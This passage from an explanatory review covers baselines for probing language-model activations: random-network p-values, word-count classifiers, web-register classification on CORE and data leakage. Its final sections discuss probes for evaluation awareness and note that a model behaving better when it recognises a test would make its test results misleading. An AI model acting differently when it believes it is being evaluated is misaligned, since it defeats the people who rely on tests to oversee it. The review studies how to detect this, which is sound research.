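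Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, randomised the word vectors too. When trained on all the labelled sentences, a probe on the first layer of an untrained recurrent network got 93.8% of part-of-speech tags right, compared with 96.7% for a probe on a trained language model. With 1% of those sentences, the scores were 74.5% and 94.8%. They suspected that, given enough examples, the probe memorises which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a token's state, and probes on the untrained networks did better than those on every trained one.

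### A p-value from random networks

Neither study tested whether a trained network's lead could be due to luck in drawing the random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025, revised November 2026) proposes a test for this. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it did not correct for the many comparisons it made. Méloux and colleagues use random networks in the same way, as systems in which a sound method should find nothing.

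The experimenter draws B random networks and gives each one the same texts, the same probe and the same split into training and test data. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The two added 1s count the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same distribution, and its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. It would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1).

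| Random networks scoring at least as high | p for B = 20 | p for B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 1/101 = 0.0099 |
| 1 | 2/21 = 0.095 | 2/101 = 0.020 |
| 4 | 5/21 = 0.24 | 5/101 = 0.0495 |
| 5 | 6/21 = 0.29 | 6/101 = 0.059 |

With 20 random networks, the trained one has to beat them all for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With 100, up to four can match or beat it. The test is valid for any number of random networks, but a small number limits how low the p-value can go. If Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used a single random copy of Mistral-7B, as their description suggests, their comparison could not produce a p-value below 0.5, however large the gap between the trained and random networks.

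The test also has to allow for any search for the best score. The Mistral experiment has 96 averaged vectors per passage. The simplest correction for 96 separate tests divides the threshold by 96, so p must be about 0.0005 or less and B must be at least 1,919. Comparing the best of the trained network's 96 scores with the best of each random network's 96 is only one test, so it needs a much smaller B.

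Random networks need no training, so most of the compute goes to running the texts through them. For the generated collection, twenty random copies of Mistral-7B would process about 65,000 chunks in total, less than three times the number of texts in CORE.

### How much random networks vary

Zhang and Bowman tested two untrained networks with different random weights. Their first-layer scores differed by only 0.1 percentage points when the probe was trained on all the labels, and by up to 1.1 points when it was trained on 1% of them. The spread is much wider in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models of electrical brain recordings. There, two random draws of the same model differ by 0.030 on average, and in the worst case one scores 0.857 and the other 0.741. A trained model scoring 0.80 would rank below the first draw and above the second.

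Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained small GPT-2 models on different kinds of text and used linear regression on their activations to predict people's brain responses to language. On two of the four benchmarks, all five models trained on children's stories predicted these responses better than all three random networks. With so few random networks, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the study's twelve tests (p = 0.145).

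Adding more random networks does not make up for testing on a narrow range of datasets. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares seven pretrained models with random networks of the same architecture, using five random draws each. Pretraining raises accuracy by 2.58 percentage points on average, but the pretrained model scores lower in 53 of 183 comparisons, and only one model's gain is significant after correction. Scores vary little between random draws, but the benefit of pretraining varies a lot between datasets. The benefit also varies between models. In *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026), which averages macro F1 over 78 tasks about molecular structure, most models gain substantially from pretraining, but one gains almost nothing and another gets slightly worse.

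A tiny p-value for genre on the Mistral-generated texts would therefore be evidence that the trained network beats random ones on those texts, but it would not guarantee a similar lead on CORE.

### Which parts to randomise

Resetting every weight is one way to build a null model, a system known to lack the learned structure being studied. Méloux and colleagues list several others, and the conclusion depends on which one the trained network outperforms.

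| Null model | What it keeps | What a lead over it would show |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Tokeniser and architecture | Training made the label easier to read somewhere in the network |
| Word vectors kept, layers random | Also the learned word vectors | The trained layers add something to the word vectors |
| One block reset | Every layer but one | The learned weights of that layer matter |
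| States rotated | Distances and angles between states | The result depends on individual dimensions |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training made a difference |

Researchers use "untrained" both for an entirely random network, as in Zhang and Bowman, and for a network with random layers but trained word vectors, as in Conneau and colleagues, so the two baselines are easy to confuse. If training has given "wizard" and "sorcerer" similar vectors, a genre probe on the trained network can beat one on an entirely random network through that similarity alone. Keeping the trained word vectors in the baseline removes this advantage, so any remaining lead must come from the trained layers.

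Resetting one block (a single layer's attention and MLP) is harder to interpret. The layers above it receive inputs unlike those in training, so the score may drop even if that block added no information about genre. The score may also barely change, because the residual stream still carries what the earlier layers added.

Rotation multiplies every state by the same random matrix Q, which turns the vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. This also rotates the averaged activation x, and a linear probe can compensate by rotating its weights:

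(Qw) · (Qx) = w · x

The rotated weights have the same norm as the original ones, so the L2 penalty is also the same. Unless the experimenter standardises each dimension after the rotation, a linear probe gets exactly the same score as before, so this null model is no use for testing the probe. Rotation is useful for testing claims about single dimensions, such as the sign patterns that Nalagatla and colleagues studied. It can also lower the score of a decision tree, which splits on one dimension at a time.

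### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

Méloux and colleagues tried their test on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. The first is close to genre probing, because the label belongs to the whole text and a linear probe predicts it from averaged activations. They took 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews and trained a probe on each layer of BERT to predict whether each sentence was positive or negative. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats until every sentence has been in the test set.

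Every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none scored significantly higher than the random networks. At a threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer.

This result is surprising because Vargas and colleagues found that a trained GPT-2 beat a random one by almost 30 points at telling positive from negative tweets. The two experiments differ in model, texts and pooling, so either result could be the less typical one. The lack of significance also doesn't prove that the networks are equally good. The trained BERT's advantage grew towards the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it there.

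In the second task, the probe predicted the part of speech of single tokens in 500 sentences from a news dataset. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, the only ones that did significantly better than the random networks. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information. A word's identity already predicts much of its part of speech, and random layers preserve this information.

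The third task used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and a list of place names. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each name and trained a linear regression to predict the place's latitude and longitude. They measured R², the share of variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. The random networks in this task kept the trained word vectors.

| Activations | R² |
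|---|---|
| Word vectors alone | about 0.45 |
| Last layer, random layers on trained word vectors | about 0.38 |
| Last layer, fully trained network | higher than random by about 25 standard deviations |

Much of the geographic information is already in the word vectors, possibly because pieces of names such as "San" or "burg" are more common in some regions than others. Random layers lose a little of this information, and trained layers do slightly better. If the random networks had also used random word vectors, the trained network's lead would have included everything those vectors gained from training, and a reader might have attributed that gain to the layers.

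The figure of 25 standard deviations is the gap between the trained and random networks' scores, divided by the spread among the random networks' scores. When those scores are close together, even a small gap is many standard deviations, so the figure does not measure the size of the improvement. A genre experiment should therefore report the raw scores next to any such figure.

### Story labels in reset networks

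Finke and colleagues compared two kinds of reset on labels that resemble genre. GPT-4o-mini wrote their stories to match labels from lists of 48 topics, 63 themes, 23 styles and 26 narrative features, so random guessing is right only 2% to 4% of the time. The labels are hard to recover from a finished story, and GPT-4o-mini picked the right topic 49% of the time but the right theme, style or narrative feature only 15% to 23% of the time. Probes on all but the smallest of the team's own models were more accurate.

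The researchers then reset some or all of their 35-million-parameter model and retrained the probes. The probes kept 50% to 80% of their original accuracy when only the attention parts were reset, and about 40% when everything was. For example, if a probe on the trained network named 60% of topics correctly (an invented figure), its accuracy would fall to between 30% and 48% after the first reset and to about 24% after the second, which is still far above the 2% for guessing.

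The fully reset network still preserves information about word frequencies through random projection. The first reset also keeps the trained word vectors and MLPs, which probably explains its higher scores. But the percentages don't measure exactly how much each part contributes to accuracy, because resetting attention also gives the trained MLPs inputs they weren't trained on.

On these labels, training the network more than doubled the probes' accuracy, a much bigger effect than the "surprisingly small" gap that Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues described for genre. The number of classes may explain part of the difference. With five genres, a probe on a random network can already score so high that training can add little, which is less likely with 48 topics.

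The pooling differs as well. Finke and colleagues' best rule weights each token according to its own state, so the pooled vector contains products of activations and the probe as a whole is not linear. Mean pooling might have given different percentages.

Finke and colleagues also added noise to the activations while training the probes, which lowered accuracy by only a few percent. They take this as a sign that the probes are unlikely to rely on something spurious. The inference is weak, because a probe that relies on word frequencies would tolerate moderate noise too. The stories average about 225 words, and pooling over that many words cancels most of the noise.

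### Scores that training hardly changes

Some scores are about the same for trained and random networks even when the networks work very differently. Heap and colleagues found this with sparse autoencoders. They had a language model write an explanation of what each autoencoder component responds to, then had a language model use the explanation to judge whether the component responds to tokens highlighted in other texts. In many settings, explanations for random networks scored nearly as high as those for trained ones, whether or not the random networks kept the trained word vectors. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

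The random networks' scores are high because their components tend to respond to only one or a few tokens, and a component that responds only to the word "the", for example, is very easy to explain.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a fully trained language model but keeps parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders score 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They score 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a concept with a probe that uses only a few components, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing the model's behaviour by editing components.

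### Easy test items and ceilings

The test set can also make the gap small. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets used to probe for grammar and meaning. In many of them, most test items also occur in the training data, always with the same label, so a probe can answer them from memory. In one part-of-speech dataset, a probe can get 97% of the test items right this way. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed such items and rescored the probes. The table gives results for a linear probe on BERT. The scores on all items are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

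| Task | Trained and random, all items | Gap | Trained and random, harder items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 96.8% and 66.0% | 31 | 83.3% and 24.8% | 59 |
| Names of people, places and so on (OntoNotes) | 92.9% and 50.7% | 42 | 88.0% and 35.8% | 52 |
| Whether two words have a direct grammatical link (Penn Treebank) | 68.9% and 66.3% | 3 | 64.5% and 63.1% | 1 |

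In 11 of the 17 datasets, removing the easy items hurt the random networks more than the trained ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that simple probes can show the difference if the test data are clean, and that description length may be unnecessary for large datasets. But their filter favours the trained network, because many of the remaining items are words absent from the probe's training data, and a random network gives such words vectors unrelated to those the probe was trained on. The wider gap describes performance on unfamiliar items, which are a small minority in the part-of-speech data.

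Passages seldom recur word for word, but genre collections have easy items of their own. A chunk full of semicolons and curly brackets is one. A chunk about Archimedes is another, if the probe has trained on the rest of his story. Suppose 80% of the test passages are so easy that probes on both networks get them all right, and on the other 20% the trained network scores 90% and the random one 50%. The overall accuracies are then

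trained: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98

random: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

A gap of 40 points on the difficult passages has become a gap of 8.

Error reduction avoids this problem. It is the share of the random network's errors that the trained network eliminates:

error reduction = (trained − random) / (1 − random)

In the example, the relative reduction in error is 0.08/0.10 = 80% for the whole test set and 0.40/0.50 = 80% for the difficult passages. The two percentages match because passages that both probes classify correctly add no errors for either probe. The same 8-point gap is a much smaller reduction when accuracy is lower. An increase from 0.63 to 0.71 reduces the error by only 0.08/0.37 = 22%.

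Zhang and Bowman's results show how the two measures can conflict. Their second task used 1,327 detailed tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The scores below are for the first layer of one untrained network and of the language model trained on the most data.

| Task and share of labels | Untrained | Trained | Difference | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all labels | 93.8% | 96.7% | 2.9 points | 47% |
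| Detailed tags, all labels | 85.3% | 93.0% | 7.7 points | 52% |
| Part of speech, 1% of labels | 74.5% | 94.8% | 20.3 points | 80% |
| Detailed tags, 1% of labels | 62.0% | 83.9% | 21.9 points | 58% |

With all the labels, training removes about half the errors in both tasks, although the accuracy gap between the trained and random networks is far larger for the detailed tags than for the parts of speech. With 1% of the labels, the gaps are almost equal, but training removes 80% of the errors in one task and 58% in the other.

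Error reduction has its own weaknesses. It assumes that a perfect score is possible. If 2% of the labels in a collection are wrong or could go either way, a probe can't reliably get above 0.98. Improving from 0.90 to 0.98 then removes every avoidable error, but the formula gives a reduction of only 80%. This matters a great deal on CORE, where pages that mix genres can have a single label, which probably puts the ceiling well below 1. Error reduction is also unstable when errors are few. On 650 test chunks, accuracies of 0.98 and 0.90 correspond to 13 and 65 errors, and five more mistakes by the better probe would lower the reduction from 80% to 72%. The formula is also meant for accuracy, not macro F1. Macro F1 averages over genres of different sizes, so 1 minus macro F1 is not the share of passages misclassified.

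### What a lead over random weights leaves open

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues took their trained network's advantage over random ones as a sign of "true representations", but training can also make a spurious cue easier for a probe to detect.

In an invented example, all the stories in the training set are about magic, all the explanations are about computing, and the probes use only the subject. On the random network, the probe identifies the subject when a test passage contains subject words that appeared in training, which happens in 70% of passages, and assigns one of the two labels at random in the rest. The trained network gives related words similar vectors, so its probe identifies the subject in 96% of passages. The experimenter then tries a second test set, with stories about computing and explanations of magic tricks.

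| Test set | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects as in training | 70% + half of 30% = 85% | 96% + half of 4% = 98% |
| Subjects swapped | half of 30% = 15% | half of 4% = 2% |

Neither probe has learned anything about genre, even though the one on the trained network scores 13 points higher on the first test set and makes 87% fewer errors than the one on the random network. If 100 random networks all scored about 85% on that set, p would be 0.0099. When the subjects change, the trained network's probe does worse than the random network's because its predictions depend more consistently on the wrong cue.

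Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, raise a related objection about grammar. Their context-only hypothesis is that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words, which the network has stored in each token's state. To show this is possible, they trained a small neural network to pick out a word's neighbours from more than 8,000 candidates, given the word's BERT state. At the best layers, it identified the next word 62% of the time and the previous word 51%. Accuracy fell to 24% for words two positions away and 15% for words three positions away. With BERT's word vectors alone, accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

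Random and trained networks both mix in neighbouring words, but Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a trained network may simply compress this context better, so comparing the two doesn't isolate grammar. That would require a baseline that matches the trained representation in everything except grammar, and nobody can build one without already understanding what the representation contains.

Zhang and Bowman drew the opposite conclusion from their own results. Probes on their trained networks were worse than probes on untrained ones at identifying neighbouring words but better at tagging, so the tagging probes must have been using something beyond the neighbours' identities. The two positions differ partly over what counts as structure. After training, it may be impossible to recover from a state that the next word was "walked" but still possible to recover that it was some form of "walk". For Kunz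 and Kuhlmann, this is still information about context, and for many tasks it would be almost as useful as the exact word.

The two groups also got opposite results when they cut the training data. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that with a few hundred examples, BERT's word vectors alone predicted grammatical relations better than its sixth layer did. A likely reason is that the two studies used different baselines. BERT's word vectors are trained and already place related words together, while Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks had random ones. Restricting the data is therefore a good way to tell random word vectors from trained ones, but it may not show what the layers add.

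Some learned shortcuts show up only in a comparison with other trained networks. Parra trained models of the same size on children's stories and on computer code. On one set of sentences, the correlation between predicted and measured brain responses was 0.122 for the story models, 0.069 for the code models and 0.064 for the random networks. The story models' advantage over the code models was significant, so it must come from something in the stories rather than from training as such.

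Parra then altered the stories before training to find out what that something was. Scrambling the word order lowered the score by 0.004, which was not significant. Scrambling the order and swapping words for others of the same part of speech gave 0.096, compared with 0.107 for intact stories. A model can apparently learn most of what helps on this task from text that no longer makes sense.

The same experiment would work for genre. A model trained on scrambled text could learn which words tend to occur together but very little grammar, and a probe on it would show how well genre can be identified from that kind of learning alone. Training a model of Mistral-7B's size this way would be very expensive, but Finke and colleagues trained each of their story models in 12 hours or less on a single graphics processor.

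## Word counts, length and layout as explanations of a high score

The baseline for a genre probe that takes the least compute is a classifier that uses only the text, without a neural network. If a probe scores 0.98 and a word-count classifier scores 0.97 on the same passages, the probe's score is weak evidence about what the network computed. Word counts are usually harder to beat than a random network, whose averaged activations hold the same counts in a compressed and noisy form.

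| Input to the classifier | What it can pick up |
|---|---|
| Length of the text | A forum reply is shorter than a research article |
| Layout, such as line breaks, brackets and lettered options | Code, recipes, multiple-choice questions |
| Counts of very common words | "I" and "you" in conversation |
| Counts of all words | Also "thread" in forums and "minister" in news |
| Counts of character four-grams | Also word endings and punctuation |

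A character four-gram is any run of four characters, spaces included. "Stir it" contains four of them: "Stir", "tir ", "ir i" and "r it".

A retrained language model such as BERT also takes only the text as input, but it uses what it learned in pretraining, so a lower score than BERT's doesn't show that a probe relies on surface statistics. A probe that only matches a word-count classifier may be relying on them.

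### Genre classifiers before probing

Researchers classified web genres from surface cues for years before anyone probed a transformer. *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar for the stable identification* (Laippala, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies that used common words, character sequences or the structure of web pages. In one of these studies, Sharoff and colleagues compared several kinds of features on six collections of 250 to 6,200 pages. Their best accuracies, 86% and 97%, came from recording only whether each character four-gram occurred in a page, not how often.

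Layout probably helps too. Asheghi and colleagues reached 79% on a collection of 15 web genres with character sequences from the plain text, and 90% with a mixture of words, grammar, text statistics and page elements such as headers and links. Layout may account for only part of that gain, since the mixture also adds other features.

Classifiers that didn't use a language model reached accuracies in the high nineties on small collections with clear-cut genres, but they generalised poorly. Sharoff and colleagues found that many of the most important features reflected the subjects of a particular collection. Petrenz and Webber used texts labelled for both genre and topic, and found that performance dropped considerably when they changed the mix of topics in the test set.

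Laippala, Egbert and colleagues ran a broader version of this test on 25,178 web pages in 26 registers. They trained and tested a linear classifier 100 times on different parts of the collection, keeping the mix of registers the same so that only the pages' subjects and styles varied. Adding grammatical features made the results more stable, whereas several of the feature sets that had scored best in earlier studies were less stable. But Biber and Egbert had earlier tried 44 grammatical features alone and got only 34% precision and 40% recall. The features that carry over best to new texts therefore seem to be weak predictors of register, while the strong predictors partly reflect topic.

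### CORE and its classifiers

Those 25,178 pages came from CORE, the source of the second collection in the Mistral experiment. CORE's compilers ran Google searches for very common three-word English phrases in late 2012 and sampled from the results. Most earlier collections were built by starting from a list of genres and finding good examples of each. Four crowdworkers independently labelled each CORE page, first with a main register and then, if they could, with a subregister. The compilers revised the list of registers during labelling and ended up with 8 main registers and 47 subregisters.

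A page gets every label that at least two of its four coders chose, so a page with two votes for "narrative" and two for "opinion" is a hybrid with both labels. Hybrids are common, and about a fifth of the pages labelled "opinion" are also labelled "narrative".

Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues trained four classifiers on all 48,452 pages. The table gives micro F1, which pools all decisions, so common registers affect the score more than rare ones.

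| Classifier | 56 labels, several per page | 460 label combinations, one per page |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 68% | 56% |
| BERT Base | 67% | 55% |
| fastText | 62% | 53% |
| Convolutional network | 59% | 41% |

The fastText classifier resembles a mean-pooled linear probe. It averages vectors for the words, word fragments and short phrases in a text and applies a linear classifier to the average. Unlike a probe, it can adjust the vectors during training. It uses almost no information about word order beyond neighbouring words, yet on CORE it scores within six points of BERT Large on separate labels and within three on combinations. A slightly extended bag of words can therefore achieve most of BERT's performance on this dataset.

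The convolutional network detects short word patterns and keeps only the strongest match for each, so it discards how often a pattern occurs. This may be one reason it does worst. Another may be that its word vectors were frozen.

BERT can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues mostly gave it the beginning of each page. They tested whether this mattered by cutting pages into blocks. A model trained on first blocks did better than one trained on blocks from the whole page, but its score fell by almost ten points when it was tested on later parts. Combining the predictions for all blocks did not help. Titles, greetings and opening formulas tend to come at the start of a page, as do many clues to its register.

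The crowdworkers may also have read only the opening of each page before choosing a label. The researchers doubt this because the 2021 linear classifier reached an F1 of 74.5% using features from entire pages.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Model size has made little difference to scores on CORE. In *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) used 72,504 documents in 16 languages and a simplified list of 25 labels. They retrained several multilingual models and compared them on the five languages with the most data. Four models with up to 3.5 billion parameters had a micro F1 of 76% or 77%. Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, got 74%, though the researchers had to store its weights at low precision. Raising the input limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens also made almost no difference.

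Henriksson and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the texts. They used a program that flags documents whose labels conflict strongly with a model's predictions, and it flagged 24% of the collection. On the other 76%, a model trained on all the data scored 89%, and one trained only on unflagged documents scored 91%. On the flagged documents, the same models scored 42% and 39%, respectively.

This evidence is partly circular. The program flags documents that a model of the same kind misclassifies, so removing them would raise the score even if every label were correct. Disagreement between human coders is better evidence. In the English CORE, at least three of the four coders agreed on only 69% of the texts. The Finnish version has less than a quarter as many documents, but its labels are more consistent. Models trained on a single language scored 79% on the Finnish version and 74% on the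 English one.

Some pages are hard to label however careful the coder is. One page in the collection urges readers to go without meat on Mondays. It clearly aims to persuade, but no subregister fits because it sells nothing and isn't an editorial. Hybrids are also difficult to classify. Classifiers often can't tell whether a page is a hybrid, although they can identify the registers in one reasonably well. The best overall score, 79%, came from a model trained only on single-register pages and tested on all pages.

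### What to compare the Mistral probe with

The probe's 0.71 on CORE looks impressive next to BERT's 68%, but the two figures measure different things.

| Classifier | Texts | Labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large, retrained | 48,452 | 56, several per page | 68% (micro) |
| Linear classifier on words and grammar | 25,178 | 26, one per page | 74.5% |
| XLM-R Large, retrained | 47,853 | 9 main registers, several per page | 76% (micro), 74% (macro) |
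| Best probe on Mistral-7B | 23,323 | 8 merged categories, one per page | 71% (macro) |

The score in the second row is higher than in the first because the task was easier, with hybrid pages excluded and fewer labels. The macro F1 of 74% for XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, is the closest comparison for the probe, but the categories differ and XLM-R had to find every label of a hybrid page.

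The number of categories is a poor guide to difficulty. Kuzman and colleagues scored 66% with 47 CORE labels and 80% with a nine-genre scheme that combines several collections. But when Henriksson and colleagues mapped their 25 labels onto those nine genres, their multilingual model scored 77% both before and after the mapping. They attribute much of the earlier difference to a smaller model and to forcing each text into a single category.

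Training a text-only classifier on the same texts and eight categories as the probe, and computing its macro F1 on the same test texts, would show how far surface statistics can explain the probe's score of 0.71. Ambiguous pages would lower both scores, so the difference between them would be easier to interpret than either score alone. The same comparison on the generated collection would show whether 0.98 is remarkable for texts that one model wrote from similar prompts.

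A single text-only score can still be misleading if the classifier is badly tuned. It makes sense to try both words and character sequences as features, to choose the strength of the penalty on a separate set of texts, and to tune the probe in the same way.

### Leakage through documents, sources and topics

Text-only classifiers and probes can both exploit anything that training and test passages share, including features that would be absent in real use. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage.

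| What training and test passages share | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A document | Two pieces of the tale about Archimedes | Keep all pieces of a document on the same side of the split |
| A source | Two pages from one forum, with the same menus and signatures | Test on websites that are absent from training |
| A topic | Advice pages that are mostly about health | Test on new topics, or collect every genre on every topic |

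Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues split CORE so that the training and test sets have the same proportions of each label, but pages from the same website or on the same topic can appear in both sets. If a forum contributed several pages, a classifier can learn the forum's name from those in the training set and use it to classify those in the test set.

Henriksson and colleagues extracted the words that contributed most to their classifier's decisions. For English discussions, the top words include "answers", "question" and "thread", which suit any forum, but also "cycling" and "rescue". For spoken texts, they include "interview" and "speech", but also "philosophy" and "architecture". The researchers attributed words like "cycling" and "philosophy" to the topics of particular documents.

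A more recent collection shows how closely topic and register can be tied on the web. Razzaghi, Henriksson and Laippala (2026), in *ParsCORE*, labelled a sample of 2,000 Persian web pages and trained classifiers that reached a micro F1 of 0.76. They also ranked the words that best distinguish each register. Half of the top ten for advice pages concern health: "hormonal", "fat", "diabetes", "body" and "inflammatory". Others, such as "don't", "avoid" and "you can", would fit advice on any topic. The list for news has many words like "minister", "deputy" and "council".

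A classifier that treats "diabetes" as a sign of advice will do well on a random test set from these pages but misclassify a news report about diabetes.

Splitting the data more carefully cannot help when each genre comes from its own single source. If all the stories come from one website and all the instructions from another, holding out a website removes a whole genre from training. The experimenter then needs at least two sources for each genre, one for training and another for testing. Rewriting the same content in several forms is better still.

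### A test detector that responds to layout

Text type can also distort probes meant to detect something other than genre. Some safety researchers train probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaved better whenever it recognised a test, its test results would be misleading. Researchers typically train these probes by contrasting questions from standard benchmarks with messages from real users. Many benchmark questions are multiple-choice and few user messages are, so a probe can separate the two by format.

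Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed form with purpose to find out which of them the probe uses:

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three well-known benchmarks | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free form | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations | User messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

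The language model DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting. The benchmark questions were typically twice as long as the user messages, so Devbunova selected user messages that matched them in length, with 1,076 of each. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, not on averaged activations. The results below are for layer 24, and the other layers gave nearly the same figures.

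| Share of prompts the probe classified as tests | Benchmark questions | Rewritten user messages | MuTual lines | User messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on benchmark questions and user messages only | 98.8% | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on all four sets | 98.5% | 7.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The first probe is right more than 99% of the time on the two kinds of text it was trained on, but its accuracy averaged over all four sets is 51%, about chance. It flags nearly every user message in benchmark format and misses every MuTual line.

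DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the user messages in an academic tone without changing their layout. The probe classified almost none of these as tests, so a formal style alone has next to no effect. The probe seems to respond to the template of a benchmark question, which is closer to a genre convention in Biber and Conrad's sense than to a register. Using only the last token may exaggerate the template's effect. In a multiple-choice question, that token usually belongs to an answer option, while evidence of tone is spread over the whole text, so averaging over all tokens would capture tone better.

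Rewriting can introduce new clues. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer while rewriting, and before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites.

The second probe, trained on all four sets, could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's content in both formats, which is a simpler explanation than Devbunova's conclusion that it learned the underlying concept of a test. All the prompts labelled "ordinary use" originated in ShareGPT, and all those labelled "test" came from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual. The probe's perfect score on MuTual is some evidence for the simpler explanation, because the first line of an everyday dialogue contains little to suggest a test. MuTual's lines are also shorter than the other prompts, so the probe could have used length. A random split could also put a user message in the training set and its rewrite, with the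 same label, in the test set.

Training the probe on some sources and testing it on others, such as a new benchmark and a new collection of user messages, could help decide between these explanations. It would show whether the 7.2% holds up when the probe can no longer rely on cues to a prompt's source.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same four sets to study models' answers when asked whether a prompt is a test. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts, fell to 0.491 on these four sets, slightly below chance. It correctly rated real benchmark questions as tests, but it also rated nearly all the rewritten user messages as tests. Some models' own answers are thus sensitive to format, as probes are.

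Nayan and colleagues also report a result in the probes' favour. A probe trained on one standard set of test-like and user-like prompts kept an AUROC of 0.98 or above on paraphrases of held-out prompts, even where the accuracy of a model's own answers fell from 0.575 to 0.338. They take this as evidence of a real internal representation that doesn't depend on format.

### Surface clues in averaged activations

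That conclusion is doubtful because word counts separate the same prompts almost perfectly. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the text of its 400 prompts, a mix of synthetic multiple-choice questions and real user requests.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Counts of 725 words | 0.993 |
| Length alone | 0.595 |
| Counts of the same words, labels shuffled | 0.515 |

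The most useful words included "choice", "would" and "say" for the test prompts and "write", "message" and "me" for the user requests. Noël kept repeated prompts on the same side of each split. Only 5 of the 400 prompts were repeats, and the score would have been just 0.001 higher without this precaution.

Many of these words would probably remain after paraphrasing, so a probe could pass Nayan and colleagues' test by using vocabulary. Training a word-count classifier on the original prompts and testing it on the paraphrases would show how well a classifier can do on that test using vocabulary alone.

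Noël's main experiments use mean-pooled activations, as genre probing does, but with a direction in place of a trained classifier. The direction is the average activation for prompts that announce a test minus the average for prompts that suggest ordinary use. The score for another text is how far its averaged activations lie along this direction.

This direction depends heavily on how the prompts announce a test. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six of ordinary use, and put the same tasks inside each of the 36 pairs. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. A researcher who used only one pair could therefore have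 concluded either that larger models are better at recognising tests or that they are worse.

Noël then asked how well a direction would score if it had no meaning. One published direction is the average of 204 differences aᵢ − bᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for two versions of the same question with different answer letters. Noël gave each difference a random sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1:

d = [s₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + sₙ(aₙ − bₙ)] / n

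The direction no longer points consistently from ordinary use to tests, but everything else stays the same. This adapts the control tasks for trained probes to a method that has no training step.

Across four models and two prompt formats, the meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the random signs averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. The score is the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5, above or below, at any layer. Zero is the wrong baseline for this score because a meaningless direction can score well above zero by chance, given dozens of layers to choose from and a score that also counts separating the classes the wrong way round.

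Noël does not conclude that the published directions are meaningless. Three of the four models score at least two standard deviations above the random signs with one of the two formats, but none does with both. The published code doesn't record which format produced the published scores.

Scores also depend on details that published descriptions don't specify: which layers the maximum covers, whether the average includes start tokens and whitespace, whether the program cuts off long prompts, and how it encodes line breaks. Noël tried 12 combinations that fit the description. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor. In a separate analysis with the choices fixed, differences between the models accounted for 0.8%.

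The percentages come from four related models and comparisons between them, so they don't apply to a trained genre probe. Some of the choices do apply, including how to treat start tokens and whitespace. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also didn't state how they treated these.

### Truth probes under a change of register

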